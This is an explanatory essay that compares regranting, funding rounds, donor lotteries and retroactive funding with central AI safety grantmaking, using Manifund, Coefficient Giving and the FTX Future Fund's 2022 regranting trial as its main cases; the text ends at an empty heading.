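# Regranting, impact certificates and other decentralized ways of funding AI safety

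## How AI safety grants are usually decided, and what the alternatives change

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, through technical research, policy work and training people to do both. Outside the AI companies, most of this work earns no revenue, so the people doing it depend on grants. Most of the philanthropic money reaches them through a few central grantmakers, which are funds or foundations whose own staff or committee decides where the money goes. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

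Donors and researchers have tried several alternatives to the usual way of deciding grants, all in response to complaints about it. In regranting, an individual (the regrantor) receives a budget of someone else's money and decides which grants to make with it. In a fast funding round, a panel of evaluators judges short applications to a tight deadline. In a donor lottery, donors pool their money and one of them is picked at random to direct the whole pool. In retroactive funding, a funder pays for a project after seeing its results.

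### From first contact to payment

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages, the first of which usually begins without an application. A staff member, the grant investigator, finds a promising person or organization, talks with them and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree the idea deserves a closer look, the investigator spends one to three months on it, asking what the grantee would do, what might go wrong and how grants of different sizes would change the plan. This takes about 20 hours of the grantee's time. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months.

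The investigator then makes the case for the grant in a longer document, and a manager and senior leaders approve or reject it, often within a week or two. Finally, a separate legal entity, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, carries out due diligence and pays. This step adds time but almost never changes the outcome, as over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone through. In 2024 the median wait for payment after approval was 22 days for individuals and American nonprofits, 50 days for American universities and 76 days for universities elsewhere. After payment, the investigator typically checks in about every six months, and renewing a grant requires another investigation.

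Coefficient Giving also runs open calls, whose applicants can skip the early stages. Even then, the investigator helps shape the grant. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) describes two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, where grantmakers would ask an applicant to expand one part of a budget and shrink another, or would make the second half of a grant conditional on milestones. They also had to persuade the people who approve grants, who have far less time for each one.

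The process has become faster. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. Its example, presumably a best case, is a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. The grant was approved 12 days after the first conversation. Certain senior staff can also spend small discretionary pools without the standard approval. This is similar to regranting, except that the people holding the budgets are employees.

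### How much money moves this way

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest last updated on 1 November 2026, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at about $409 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026, and Manifund's own at about $6 million and $8 million. Manifund is a platform for public grant proposals and regranting, so it has a stake in the comparison, but it explains how it arrived at each number.

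All of these figures are estimates except Manifund's recorded 2025 total of about $5.9 million. The $409 million is the sum of two public grant lists that leave out some grants, one for a fund devoted to transformative AI ($324.3 million) and one for a fund covering global catastrophic risks ($85.0 million). Coefficient Giving's own 2025 total is $351 million, but it covers a different set of activities (technical safety, security and fieldbuilding). *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026) is the source of the $1 billion forecast. Muehlhauser works on AI grants at Coefficient Giving. The forecast looks fairly safe, since Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone and in September expected to pass $1 billion for the year. Manifund's $8 million is an extrapolation from the $7.05 million donated by 1 November.

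On these numbers, Coefficient Giving moved roughly 70 times as much as Manifund in 2025 and will move about 125 times as much in 2026. Its grants are also larger. Its 232 listed grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, while the 144 projects that received money through Manifund averaged about $41,000. Regranting is only part of Manifund's total, because other donors also use the platform. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025.

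Another alternative is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started funding in 2019. It relies on part-time recommenders rather than permanent grantmaking staff, and Manifund lists it at $35 million for 2025 and $64 million for 2026. Lightcone Commons, which launched in July 2026 as a platform for funding rounds, expects its first round to provide about $45 million in grants. Together with Manifund, they total a little under $120 million for 2026, about an eighth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit.

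### What applicants and grantmakers complain about

The oldest complaint about AI safety grantmaking is that it is slow. In 2023, Oliver Habryka, who had made grants for more than five years, wrote in Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* that applicants could wait months for an answer, often without hearing anything in the meantime. Habryka was partly concerned about small experiments, because someone who needs one grant to test an idea and another to continue after a successful test has to face the uncertainty twice, and the waiting may take longer than the test.

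The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made mostly small grants from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, a retrospective by one of its managers, gives a median response time of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, and a mean of 54 days over the fund's whole life. The fund made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023. A month is a tolerable wait, but the much higher mean suggests that a minority of applicants waited far longer than the rest. The alternatives are not always quicker. SFF holds its main round once a year, and in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, described SFF's application form as the most complicated one he had seen, and Habryka agreed.

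A related worry is that very few people make the decisions. Hazell guessed in March 2026 that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, but spent only 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. While at Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw plausibly good enough proposals wait in a queue or be rejected because nobody had time to evaluate them. Manifund adds that any grantmaker's network, location and expertise limit which projects they notice. These networks also overlap. For example, JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' safety programme. The newer mechanisms draw on some of the same people. Lowe Lundin, who heads the LTFF's successor, also evaluates grants for Lightcone Commons.

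People disagree about whether the shortage is unavoidable. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, someone who sometimes recommends grants for SFF pointed out that SFF hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars. The commenter argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do it too, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop. Muehlhauser replied that SFF's recommenders mostly respond to applications, whereas much of Coefficient Giving's work is finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes more time and context. The distinction seems fair, but it doesn't settle whether part-timers could take over reviewing Coefficient Giving's applications.

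A shortage of staff time affects small grants most. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in the first year, or around $600,000 per working week. At that rate, it is hard to justify spending a week on a $20,000 grant, however good the project. The LTFF observed that Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants tended to run from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars into the low millions, and Manifund said that Longview Philanthropy, another large funder, rarely considered grants under $200,000. There is still plenty of demand for small grants. When a new initiative, grantmaking.ai, offered $1 million in 2026, it received 581 applications and funded 33, at an average of about $30,000.

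Legal work adds to the cost. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), one of the fund's managers wrote that unusual grants, including those to individuals, had taken disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the charity that housed the fund. Most small recipients therefore depend on a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and pays out money for people or projects that are not charities. The sponsor checks that the work counts as charitable and handles the paperwork, so a donor can support a lone researcher as easily as an established nonprofit.

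This complaint has weakened somewhat in the past year. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that Coefficient Giving supports, now offers grants of up to $20,000 and takes an average of five days to decide. By Manifund's count, it had made 1,181 grants totalling $3.5 million by November 2026. A centrally run programme can evidently make small grants quickly if it is designed to.

### Counterfactual impact and the waiting game

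Counterfactual impact is the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a funder gives $50,000 to a project, and there was an 80% chance that another funder would otherwise have given the same amount at the same time. In expectation, the grant's impact is only a fifth of the project's value, plus the value of whatever the other funder does with any money the grant frees up.

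Funders who reason this way have a motive to hold back and hope that another funder will pay. Habryka called this "donor-chicken", and Manifund (2026) prefers "funder chicken". The charity evaluator GiveWell described the problem in 2014, in *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, using two donors, Alice and Bob, who both want to support the same charity. Suppose, with numbers invented for this example, that Alice and Bob have $100,000 each, and both think the best use of $100,000 is project X, which they value at 10. Each also has a second choice, worth 6 to that donor and nothing to the other.

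If Bob pays for X alone, Alice can fund her second choice and gets 16 by her own values, while Bob gets 10 by his. If they split the cost of X and spend the rest on their second choices, each gets 13. If both wait for the other and then give up on X, each gets 6. Each would rather pay for X alone than lose it (10 against 6), but does best if the other pays, so both have a reason to seem uninterested. *Philanthropic coordination*, an encyclopedia-style article on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a bad outcome in which each donor assumes the other will fund the shared favourite and nobody does.

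GiveWell recommended honesty and an even split, and soon had to apply a similar approach to a real case. A donor had disclosed a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity GiveWell recommended. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor would have gone as high as $8.3 million. If GiveWell had fully accounted for the plan, it would have steered $1 million less to SCI from others, leaving the total at $6.3 million, as if the donor had given nothing. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, SCI would have raised $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between the two, at $6.8 million, so SCI stood to receive $500,000 less than if the donor had said nothing, even though there was goodwill on both sides.

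It is unclear how often this happens in AI safety. The evidence is testimony from people in the field, including a commenter on Manifund's post who recalled reading that SFF's grantmakers were less likely to support a project if they expected Coefficient Giving to fund it. A funding gap at a good organization does not prove that funders are waiting for one another. Muehlhauser notes other possible reasons, for example that the organization wants to diversify its funders or is waiting for a grant renewal.

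### How the alternatives differ

The table compares the mechanisms with central grantmaking.

| Mechanism | Who decides | Whose money | Before or after the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central grantmaking | Staff or a committee | The foundation's or its donors' | Before |
| Regranting | One regrantor | Usually another donor's | Before |
| Fast funding round | Evaluators and the funders who choose them | The participating funders' | Before |
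| Donor lottery | One donor, drawn with odds proportional to contribution | All the contributors' | Before |
| Retroactive funding | The retroactive funder, who pays at the end | The retroactive funder's, with others covering costs until then | After |

Regranting saves time mainly by removing the committee, since Manifund makes one person responsible for each budget. In 2026 Manifund asked regrantors who work at AI companies to fund part of their own budgets, so regrantors' and donors' money is starting to become less separate. Funding rounds can also reduce, but not eliminate, the incentive for funders to wait for others to pay. Under the rules in Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), funders who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets, and if one of them changes an allocation at the end, the others may change theirs in response. But a funder who leaves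 a project off the list pays nothing towards it, so funders can still save money by feigning indifference if someone else covers the cost. Habryka acknowledged in the conversation with Chen that some SFF recommenders may similarly rank an organization low because they expect others to recommend it, and wanted funders to watch for this.

Retroactive funding is the only one of the four alternatives that leaves the funding decision until after the work is done, so someone has to pay for the work in the meantime. In the version Manifund built in 2023, investors pay for it by buying shares in a project, called impact certificates, which pay out if the project later wins a prize.

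The alternatives have done less to bring in new donors. Of the $63.1 million that SFF's recommenders allocated in its main 2026 round, Manifund attributes $34.1 million to Tallinn and $29.0 million to Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient Giving.

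## The argument for giving individuals a budget to grant

A regrantor decides how to grant a budget of someone else's money. The donor chooses the regrantor but doesn't decide on each grant, as they would if they were only taking advice. Manifund gives donors no veto over their regrantors' grants, on the grounds that the extra coordination would take up everyone's time without making the grants much better. A regrantor also has a budget to spend alone, unlike a member of a committee. LTFF managers, for example, scored proposals, and the fund supported those with a high enough average. Unlike a donor, a regrantor can't keep the money, and Manifund doesn't let its regrantors withdraw their budgets.

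Formally, regrantors only recommend grants, and Manifund reviews the recommendations and pays. How much regrantors actually decide depends on the grounds on which the reviewer may refuse. Manifund checks that a grant is legitimate, legal and within its charitable mission. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund of the FTX Foundation that pioneered the model in 2022, screened mainly for downside risk, conflicts of interest and charitable purpose. Checks like these leave the regrantor's judgment largely intact. A reviewer who also considers whether the money would do more good elsewhere is acting as a central grantmaker, with the regrantor as a well-informed adviser. According to its June 2022 update, the Future Fund had both regrantors with budgets and advisers called "grant recommenders", who had no budget but whose suggestions received some deference.

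Foundation staff can also have some of a regrantor's discretion. *Projects, People and Processes* (Karnofsky 2017) described a rule that Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded, was trying out. Its leaders wanted to understand and be excited about at least 50% of a programme officer's grants, and to see how another 40% might be exciting. They would defer entirely on the last 10%, as long as the downside was manageable. A regrantor gets roughly that level of deference for the whole budget.

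The self-funded regrantor, which Manifund introduced in 2026, is harder to classify. Someone with at least $50,000 to donate puts it into Manifund and chooses the grants, while Manifund handles the fiscal sponsorship, contracts and payments. The donor can support individuals and companies, which most donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose holders recommend gifts) can't easily do, and can also make loans and investments, with any proceeds returning to the Manifund account. By the definition above, this is donating one's own money through a fiscal sponsor rather than regranting, because nobody has delegated a decision. If an AI company employee puts up half of a budget and an outside donor supplies the rest, only the outside half is regranting.

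The case for regranting rests on several empirical claims. People close to the work know of good opportunities that large funders miss. Any one grantmaker runs short of excellent options as the budget grows. Individuals act faster and go looking for projects, and donors can give more to those who choose well. Calculating when splitting a budget would help requires knowing how quickly each person's options run out.

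### Local knowledge

Karnofsky's article explains why knowledge may not reach the top of a foundation's hierarchy. The people who approve a grant usually know less about it than the programme officer, who knows less than the applicant. Programme officers can therefore recommend grants that are easy to justify over the ones they think best. A regrantor doesn't have to persuade anyone, and so can act on knowledge that is hard to explain.

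Finding an overlooked project can also be worth far more than judging a borderline one correctly. Zach's *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* compares grants with a funder's bar, meaning the least valuable grant it would still make. Moving $1 million from a grant at the bar to a newly found one ten times as good adds as much value as another $9 million granted at the bar. By the same measure, securing $1 million for a project at 1.5 times the bar, or stopping a grant of that size at half the bar, adds $500,000. On these numbers, a regrantor who found one such outstanding project could get 17 borderline decisions of that size wrong and still add more value than they lost.

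It is less clear that regrantors find such projects through their networks. Joel Becker, a Manifund regrantor in 2023, expected an unusually large professional network to be the main advantage, but admitted in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* to having been "pretty wrong about my edge". Of Becker's eight grants, one came from asking the network for recommendations and one from private knowledge. Becker suspected that contacts weren't in the habit of looking out for projects, and that a $50,000 budget was too small for the ones they might suggest, such as founding an organization. Although this is one person's record, from a year in which Becker was unusually isolated, it directly tests the premise, and the result was disappointing.

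Local knowledge also adds little if regrantors know the same people as the central funders. Suppose four funders each have a 50% chance of overlooking a good project. All four will miss it about 6% of the time if their oversights are independent, but 50% of the time if they share a blind spot. Manifund conceded in 2023 that its first cohort was "extremely US/Bay Area-centric". One regrantor who lived in Latin America replied that living there had basically no effect on what they funded, and that it mattered more whether regrantors knew of different opportunities.

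On that measure, progress looks modest. Manifund's 2026 list of people it would like as regrantors has six names under "Lab employees" and one under "People with interesting networks", a category Manifund says needs more. Manifund also wants to invite staff from Coefficient Giving and Longview, whereas in 2025 it mostly avoided existing grantmakers. These grantmakers can use a regranting budget for projects too small or too odd for their employers, but they probably won't add much to the range of people and projects that funders already know about.

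### Diminishing returns

Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This can be true even if the professional is better at the job. In a made-up example, a professional who has already granted x hundred thousand dollars gets value from the next dollar at a rate of 12 − x units per $100,000. A part-time regrantor who has granted y hundred thousand gets 8 − 2y. The professional's grants start out better, and their value falls more slowly. The total value is 12x − x²/2 for the professional and 8y − y² for the regrantor. The table shows several ways to divide $1 million.

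| Division of $1 million | Professional's value | Regrantors' value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the professional | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| $200,000 to one regrantor | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| $400,000 to one regrantor | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| $100,000 to each of four regrantors | 54 | 28 | 82 |

Giving one regrantor $200,000 raises the total from 70 to 76. Beyond that, each extra dollar does less good than it would have done with the professional, and at $400,000 the gain is gone. Splitting the same $400,000 among four regrantors gives the best result in the table if each knows of different projects. This is a reason to prefer many small budgets over a few large ones. Becker also expected returns to fall faster within one regrantor's budget than at a central funder, because one person comes across fewer projects, and was less worried that additional regrantors would be worse.

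Splitting the budget doesn't always help. If the budget were only $400,000, the professional should keep all of it, because even the professional's last dollar would be worth as much as the regrantor's first. Splitting also fails if everyone chooses from the same list of projects, since a regrantor's grant then only removes an option from the professional's list.

A central funder may also stop making grants before they become poor. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* describes a minimum expected return that justifies a grant, and a funder with such a bar can save any money it can't spend on grants that meet it. If the professional in the example could save money for later grants worth 9 units per $100,000, giving any of it to a regrantor whose best grant is worth 8 would be a loss. So Manifund's claim depends on how good the professional's last grants are, which outsiders can rarely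 see.

Part-time regrantors may well investigate more carefully per dollar than a full-time grantmaker, despite the obvious objection that part-timers investigate less. Manifund suggests that regrantors spend at least five hours a month on the role. On a budget of $100,000 a year, that is about one hour for every $1,700. Muehlhauser expected a new Coefficient Giving grantmaker to direct $600,000 a week, which in a 40-hour week is one hour for every $15,000.

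Spending more time on grants doesn't make up for a lack of expertise, though. The blogger Scott Alexander gave away about $1.5 million in small grants and wrote about it in Astral Codex Ten's *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program* (2022). Five advisers' opinions of the biology proposals correlated with one another at 0.55, but Alexander's own guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15. The advisers also missed things. They recommended one project for its science, but an angel investor then pointed out that an incubator known for funding its teams well had apparently lost faith in it. Regrantors can seek this kind of help too, but it is easier to skip when they work alone.

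### Speed and initiative

In 2025 Manifund said it could get money into a grantee's bank account within a week of a regrantor's recommendation. It also argued that people who decide alone make more speculative grants than committees do. But Coefficient Giving now says it doesn't require consensus either, and it cites a grant that went from proposal to approval in three days, so speed is no longer a clear advantage of regranting.

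A better argument may be that individual grantmakers can prompt people to seek funding when they otherwise wouldn't. Three of the eight grantees asked for funding because of Becker. Central grantmakers also seek out projects, but few foundations would look for grants as small as these three, which were for $7,200, $1,750 and $1,500.

Deciding alone has drawbacks. When Manifund launched its programme, a commenter who had worked on the LTFF said they preferred that fund's practice of averaging votes and had made better grants as part of a team. Chen agreed that collaboration was generally good, but leaned towards speed for grants below about $20,000.

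The US National Science Foundation gave individual staff similar discretion from 1990 to 2006. It encouraged programme directors to fund high-risk research that might not have passed peer review (Wagner and Alexander, 2013, *Evaluating Transformative Research Programmes*). The directors made nearly 5,000 grants averaging about $54,000, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that researchers linked more than 10% of the projects to transformative results. This is encouraging, but the directors were foundation staff, and the 10% figure means little without a comparable one for peer-reviewed grants.

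### Friends and colleagues

The people whose work a regrantor knows best are often friends, colleagues or students, so local knowledge tends to come with conflicts of interest. In its 2025 guidance, Manifund was less excited about a grant by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, to the training programme MATS than about grants to Hubinger's own MATS mentees, who had less money and visibility. Many grant committees would ask a mentor to step aside from decisions about a mentee's grant.

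There is some evidence that evaluators who are close to the work judge it better, despite their bias. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied peer review at the US National Institutes of Health. Li identified reviewers who were close to an applicant's work by whether they had cited it, according to the American Economic Association. Reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and on balance the expertise slightly outweighed the bias. But I would not rely too heavily on this for regranting.

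NIH reviewers sit on committees, where other members can offset one person's bias. Citing someone's work is also a much weaker tie than friendship or employment.

Choosing the regrantors raises the same problem. In 2023 Manifund gave budgets of $50,000 each to Chen and Rachel Weinberg, who was building the website and had recently married Chen. A commenter objected that Weinberg had no record as a grantmaker. Weinberg agreed, but said making grants had led to many improvements to the site. Chen said the main donor had known in advance. Another commenter thought $10,000 would have been enough for testing. Manifund publishes the regrantor's name and reasoning for each grant, which helps outsiders notice favouritism but doesn't prevent it.

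### Projects that others have rejected

A regrantor who looks for neglected projects will also find some that better-informed funders have already turned down, so projects still seeking money are worse on average than they look. This problem is called adverse selection. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), by an LTFF grantmaker, describes anonymized cases. One applicant presented a line of research as new, but a scientist in an adjacent field said it was common. Another had received an earlier grant and produced neither results nor an explanation. Some rejections followed credible evidence of misconduct, such as plagiarism or faked data. The LTFF often kept its reasons private, partly to protect confidential information and avoid discouraging applicants. Some donors, confident that the LTFF would fund a project, funded it themselves after the LTFF had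 already rejected it.

Still, a project may lack funding because other funders had good reasons to turn it down, bad reasons, or reasons irrelevant to the regrantor, or because they never saw it. The LTFF grantmaker also recalled worrying about an applicant whom another funder had supported, apparently without the same checks, and none of the worries came true.

A commenter from Manifund replied that how much adverse selection matters depends on the range of outcomes. Suppose that out of 100 projects, one is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 and the rest about zero. Funding them all gives +600, so the main danger is missing the best project. If instead two are worth +1,000 and three are worth −1,000, funding them all gives −1,000, so careful filtering is worthwhile. The commenter's intuition was that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm. If that is right, adverse selection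 mainly wastes money, though how much harm independent funders can do is a separate question.

A comment in *Discussion about AI safety funding FB transcript* points out that regrantors can reduce the problem by asking other funders what they know, though the LTFF grantmaker found that funders often don't think to ask. The risk is also smaller for projects that regrantors discover or start themselves, since nobody else has had a chance to reject them. Becker's eight grants included both kinds, and Becker thought that Open Philanthropy had more or less passed on two of them.

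### Rewarding good choices

Manifund compares regranting budgets to votes, with more votes going to people whose earlier choices turned out well. It considers regranting easier to expand than a foundation, which has to hire, train and manage staff.

It is hard to tell skill from luck when a few big successes account for most of the value. Suppose each grant by a skilled regrantor has a 10% chance of being a hit, and each grant by an unskilled one has a 5% chance. After eight grants, 57% of the skilled regrantors and 34% of the unskilled ones will have at least one hit. If half of all regrantors are skilled, a regrantor with a hit has a 63% chance of being skilled, up only slightly from 50% after several years of waiting.

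Donors can look at other signs, such as whether larger funders later supported the same projects, which Becker cited as evidence of good judgment. But later funders may be following the regrantor. Manifund believes that public comments by two of its regrantors probably helped the research group Timaeus raise money from SFF. Scott Alexander worried about cascades like this, in which each funder's approval becomes a credential to show the next.

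Diminishing returns are also a reason not to raise a successful regrantor's budget. In the example above, a regrantor's first $100,000 produces 7 units of value, the second 5 and the third 3. A donor who gives a successful regrantor a second $100,000, rather than giving a new regrantor a first, is betting that the track record reflects enough skill to make up the 2-unit difference.

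## The FTX Future Fund's regranting programme of 2022

Regranting had its first large trial at the FTX Future Fund, which launched in late February 2022 with a team of four, led by Nick Beckstead. Its money came from the people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, mostly from the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, with major contributions from Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought it could manage up to $1 billion. Four people could hardly investigate that many grants in the usual way, so the team's main goal for 2022 was to test funding methods that could grow quickly.

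### How the programme worked

The FTX Future Fund began with 21 invited regrantors. Their budgets typically ran from $250,000 to a few million dollars, and any money they hadn't used after about six months would expire. The fund also took applications and nominations for later places. It wanted people with relevant expertise, good judgement and varied networks, who would come up with grants its own staff were likely to miss. It leaned towards people without easy access to money, and warned that many of the effective altruists it most admired would get no budget at all. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many AI safety donors belong to it.)

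Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) reported in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* that they had expanded the programme in early April to more than 100 regrantors, with budgets starting at $100,000 and mostly near the low end. They had set aside over $100 million for the trial. More than 50 grant recommenders had no budgets but could suggest grants through a short form. The fund assigned people to versions of the programme partly at random, which it thought also helped prevent quarrels over who had been left out.

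Regrantors found the grantees, dealt with them and judged the work. The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grantmaking, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund later supported projects they had seeded. This rewarded spotting projects early, but it also gave regrantors a reason to pick projects the staff would like, even though the programme was meant to cover the staff's blind spots. Paying for volume out of a budget that expired might also have encouraged careless spending. That pressure seems to have been weak, because more than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June, though others had used up their budgets and received more.

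Staff approved recommendations by default, usually within 72 hours. Under the February announcement, they made basic checks for harm and conflicts of interest. They were also less likely to approve money for organizations that effective altruist funders already commonly supported, because they mainly wanted to fund new things. This went a little beyond a safety check, since staff could turn down a good grant because the money would probably add less there. By June they were also screening for "community effects", which they didn't define.

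In one case the speed mattered. A regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund the student, Braden Leach, to work on biosecurity full time. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, before Leach had to answer a law firm's job offer.

The fund did not publish the names of its regrantors. When a reader of the June update asked for a list, other commenters defended the secrecy. They expected that named regrantors would get too many requests, and that applicants would tailor projects to whichever regrantor seemed easiest to persuade. One had heard from a former grantmaker who left the role partly because of the flattery. The same commenter conceded that secrecy makes favouritism harder to notice, but noted that the open call had given people without connections another way to seek funding. The fund had no plans to repeat the open call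 soon.

### Three routes inside one funder

By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Regrantors chose some, others came from a public call for applications, and staff found the rest. Funders rarely try several methods at once and publish the results side by side. The table gives the figures from Beckstead and colleagues, along with averages calculated from them.

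| Route | Grants | Total | Average | Grants under $50,000 | AI grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | 110 | 60 ($11 million) |
| Open call | 69 | $26–27 million | $380,000 | 6 | 15 ($5 million) |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | 3 | 1 ($5 million) |

Regrantors made nearly two thirds of the grants but gave less than a quarter of the money. Their share was larger in AI, where they made 60 of the 76 grants and gave about half of the money. Most regrants were small, but a few large ones accounted for most of the money. The 110 smallest totalled about $2 million, and the 11 largest about $23 million.

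The Future Fund's staff called regranting "the model we're currently most excited about". They thought that most regrants were opportunities they wouldn't have known about by default, which was better than they had expected. The regrants seemed "about as good as projects we're funding through other mechanisms", and the staff liked that regrantors found these new projects while taking less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call.

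The Future Fund's staff also estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of regrants, measured by dollars, without giving the regrantor any special deference. The other grants, worth roughly $6 million, depended on deferring to the regrantor's judgement. Because the estimate is measured in dollars, it mostly describes the largest grants, and all 110 of the smallest could fit well within the remaining 20%. Still, it suggests that regrantors helped mainly by bringing projects to the staff's attention, and much less by backing projects the staff would have rejected.

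The open call was, in the staff's words, "fine but we're less excited about this model right now". It drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted 4% of them. The staff had hoped to attract founders from outside the field, but most of the applications that interested them came from people already working on these problems or from effective altruists. The call took about twice as long as they had hoped, and they spent much of that time debating borderline cases. They guessed that their other activities produced more than twice as much value for their time, but still considered the call's return on both time and money reasonable. In biosecurity and disaster recovery, the open call made 16 grants worth $12 million, while regranting made 11 worth $1 million.

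The staff's own grants made up more than half of the money. The staff had expected these grants to be pretty good, but thought that the best ones would mostly get funded anyway and that the approach couldn't expand very far. They still thought so after making the grants.

This comparison has several limitations. The staff were assessing their own programme after about four months, before most grantees had produced anything. Their verdict on whether regranting was launching good new projects was "Promising signs, but too early to tell." The routes also handled grants of very different sizes. Much of the staff time spent on regranting had gone into setting it up, so the staff time per dollar granted might have fallen further.

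It is also unclear whose time they counted. One commenter asked whether the comparison with the open call included regrantors' hours. Another replied that a fair comparison would be hard either way, because an open call takes up so much of the applicants' time. If the comparison left out regrantors' hours, some of the apparent saving is work that moved from staff to regrantors.

The open call may not have had a fair test either. One commenter doubted that three weeks was long enough for someone with a full-time job and no ties to the field to develop a fundable idea. Another, who was connected to effective altruism and followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, didn't hear of the fund until mid-April, after the deadline.

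The fund could have gathered better evidence. Parker Whitfill, commenting on the update, suggested that it use the random element in its choice of regrantors to learn which kinds of grantmaker made better grants, as economists do with the random assignment of judges to court cases. It could also have waited a few years and then compared projects just above and just below its cut-off. Both methods require following up with rejected applicants as well as successful ones. The staff planned a more systematic review once the trial ended in the autumn and were working on a standard way to estimate the cost-effectiveness of all their grants, but FTX collapsed within weeks of the trial's end.

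### What regrantors funded in AI safety

Some of the Future Fund's grants are easily mistaken for regrants. Regrantors made the $5 million grant to Ought, a research group, but the fund's staff chose the $5 million grant to the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high school students. A $1.5 million grant for the mathematician Lionel Levine's alignment research came from the open call. The largest grant, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, is a borderline case. The fund's staff described it as another experiment with regranting, this time through an organization, but Longview's own staff decide where its money goes, which makes it a central grantmaker.

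These are some of the regrants for AI safety:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ought | $5 million | Elicit, a research assistant built on language models |
| ML Safety Scholars | Up to $490,000 | A nine-week summer course for up to 100 students |
| AI Impacts | Up to $250,000 | Repeating a 2016 survey of AI researchers |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | $250,000 | Prizes for finding tasks that larger language models do worse |
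| MineRL BASALT | $155,000 | A contest in training AI with human feedback, using Minecraft |
| Andi Peng | $42,600 | Four months of salary and computing for alignment research |
| Thomas Kwa | $37,500 | Three months of AI safety research |

Ought's grant was nearly half of the money that regrantors gave to AI. Regrantors also made more than 20 small grants, of $3,000 to $20,000 each, for university students to spend a summer on research or study, mostly in AI safety.

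Later records exist for only a few of these projects. According to METR's *Thomas Kwa*, Kwa worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organization, and did research through the MATS programme before joining METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Kwa became a main author of METR's research on the length of tasks AI can complete. Kwa's own profile, *Thomas Kwa*, now lists OpenAI as the employer. The small grants were meant to start careers like this, but someone promising enough to attract a regrantor's attention might have had one anyway. Successful grantees are also easier to trace than those who left the field.

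The Inverse Scaling Prize went ahead, but *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the paper that came out of the contest, credits Open Philanthropy rather than the Future Fund for the prize money. Open Philanthropy recommended $49,500 for the contest, about a fifth of the original regrant. A central grantmaker seems to have rescued a project that a regrantor had picked, which is modest evidence that the regrantor chose well.

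The survey of AI researchers also continued. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents a later round, though it is unclear how much the regrant contributed to it. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which was to administer the money for the Minecraft contest, returned everything it had received from FTX, according to its announcement, *BERI returns all FTX funds*.

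Outsiders can't assess the whole programme from examples like these. By late July the fund had published 46 regrants worth about $14.5 million, less than half the value of the regrants it had made by mid-June.

### The collapse

FTX could not repay its customers and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The Future Fund's whole team had resigned the day before the filing, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). They wrote in an open letter that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor".

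Some people had already made plans that depended on the money. A doctoral student at Cambridge told Reuters they had to drop out when a grant never arrived, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. Grantees who had been paid feared that they would have to return the money, and some wondered whether they ought to return it even if nobody made them. Open Philanthropy invited stranded grantees in AI safety, biosecurity and effective altruism to apply to it instead. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, it applied its standard test of cost-effectiveness, so a promise from the Future Fund did not guarantee a replacement grant.

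### Claims on the grantees

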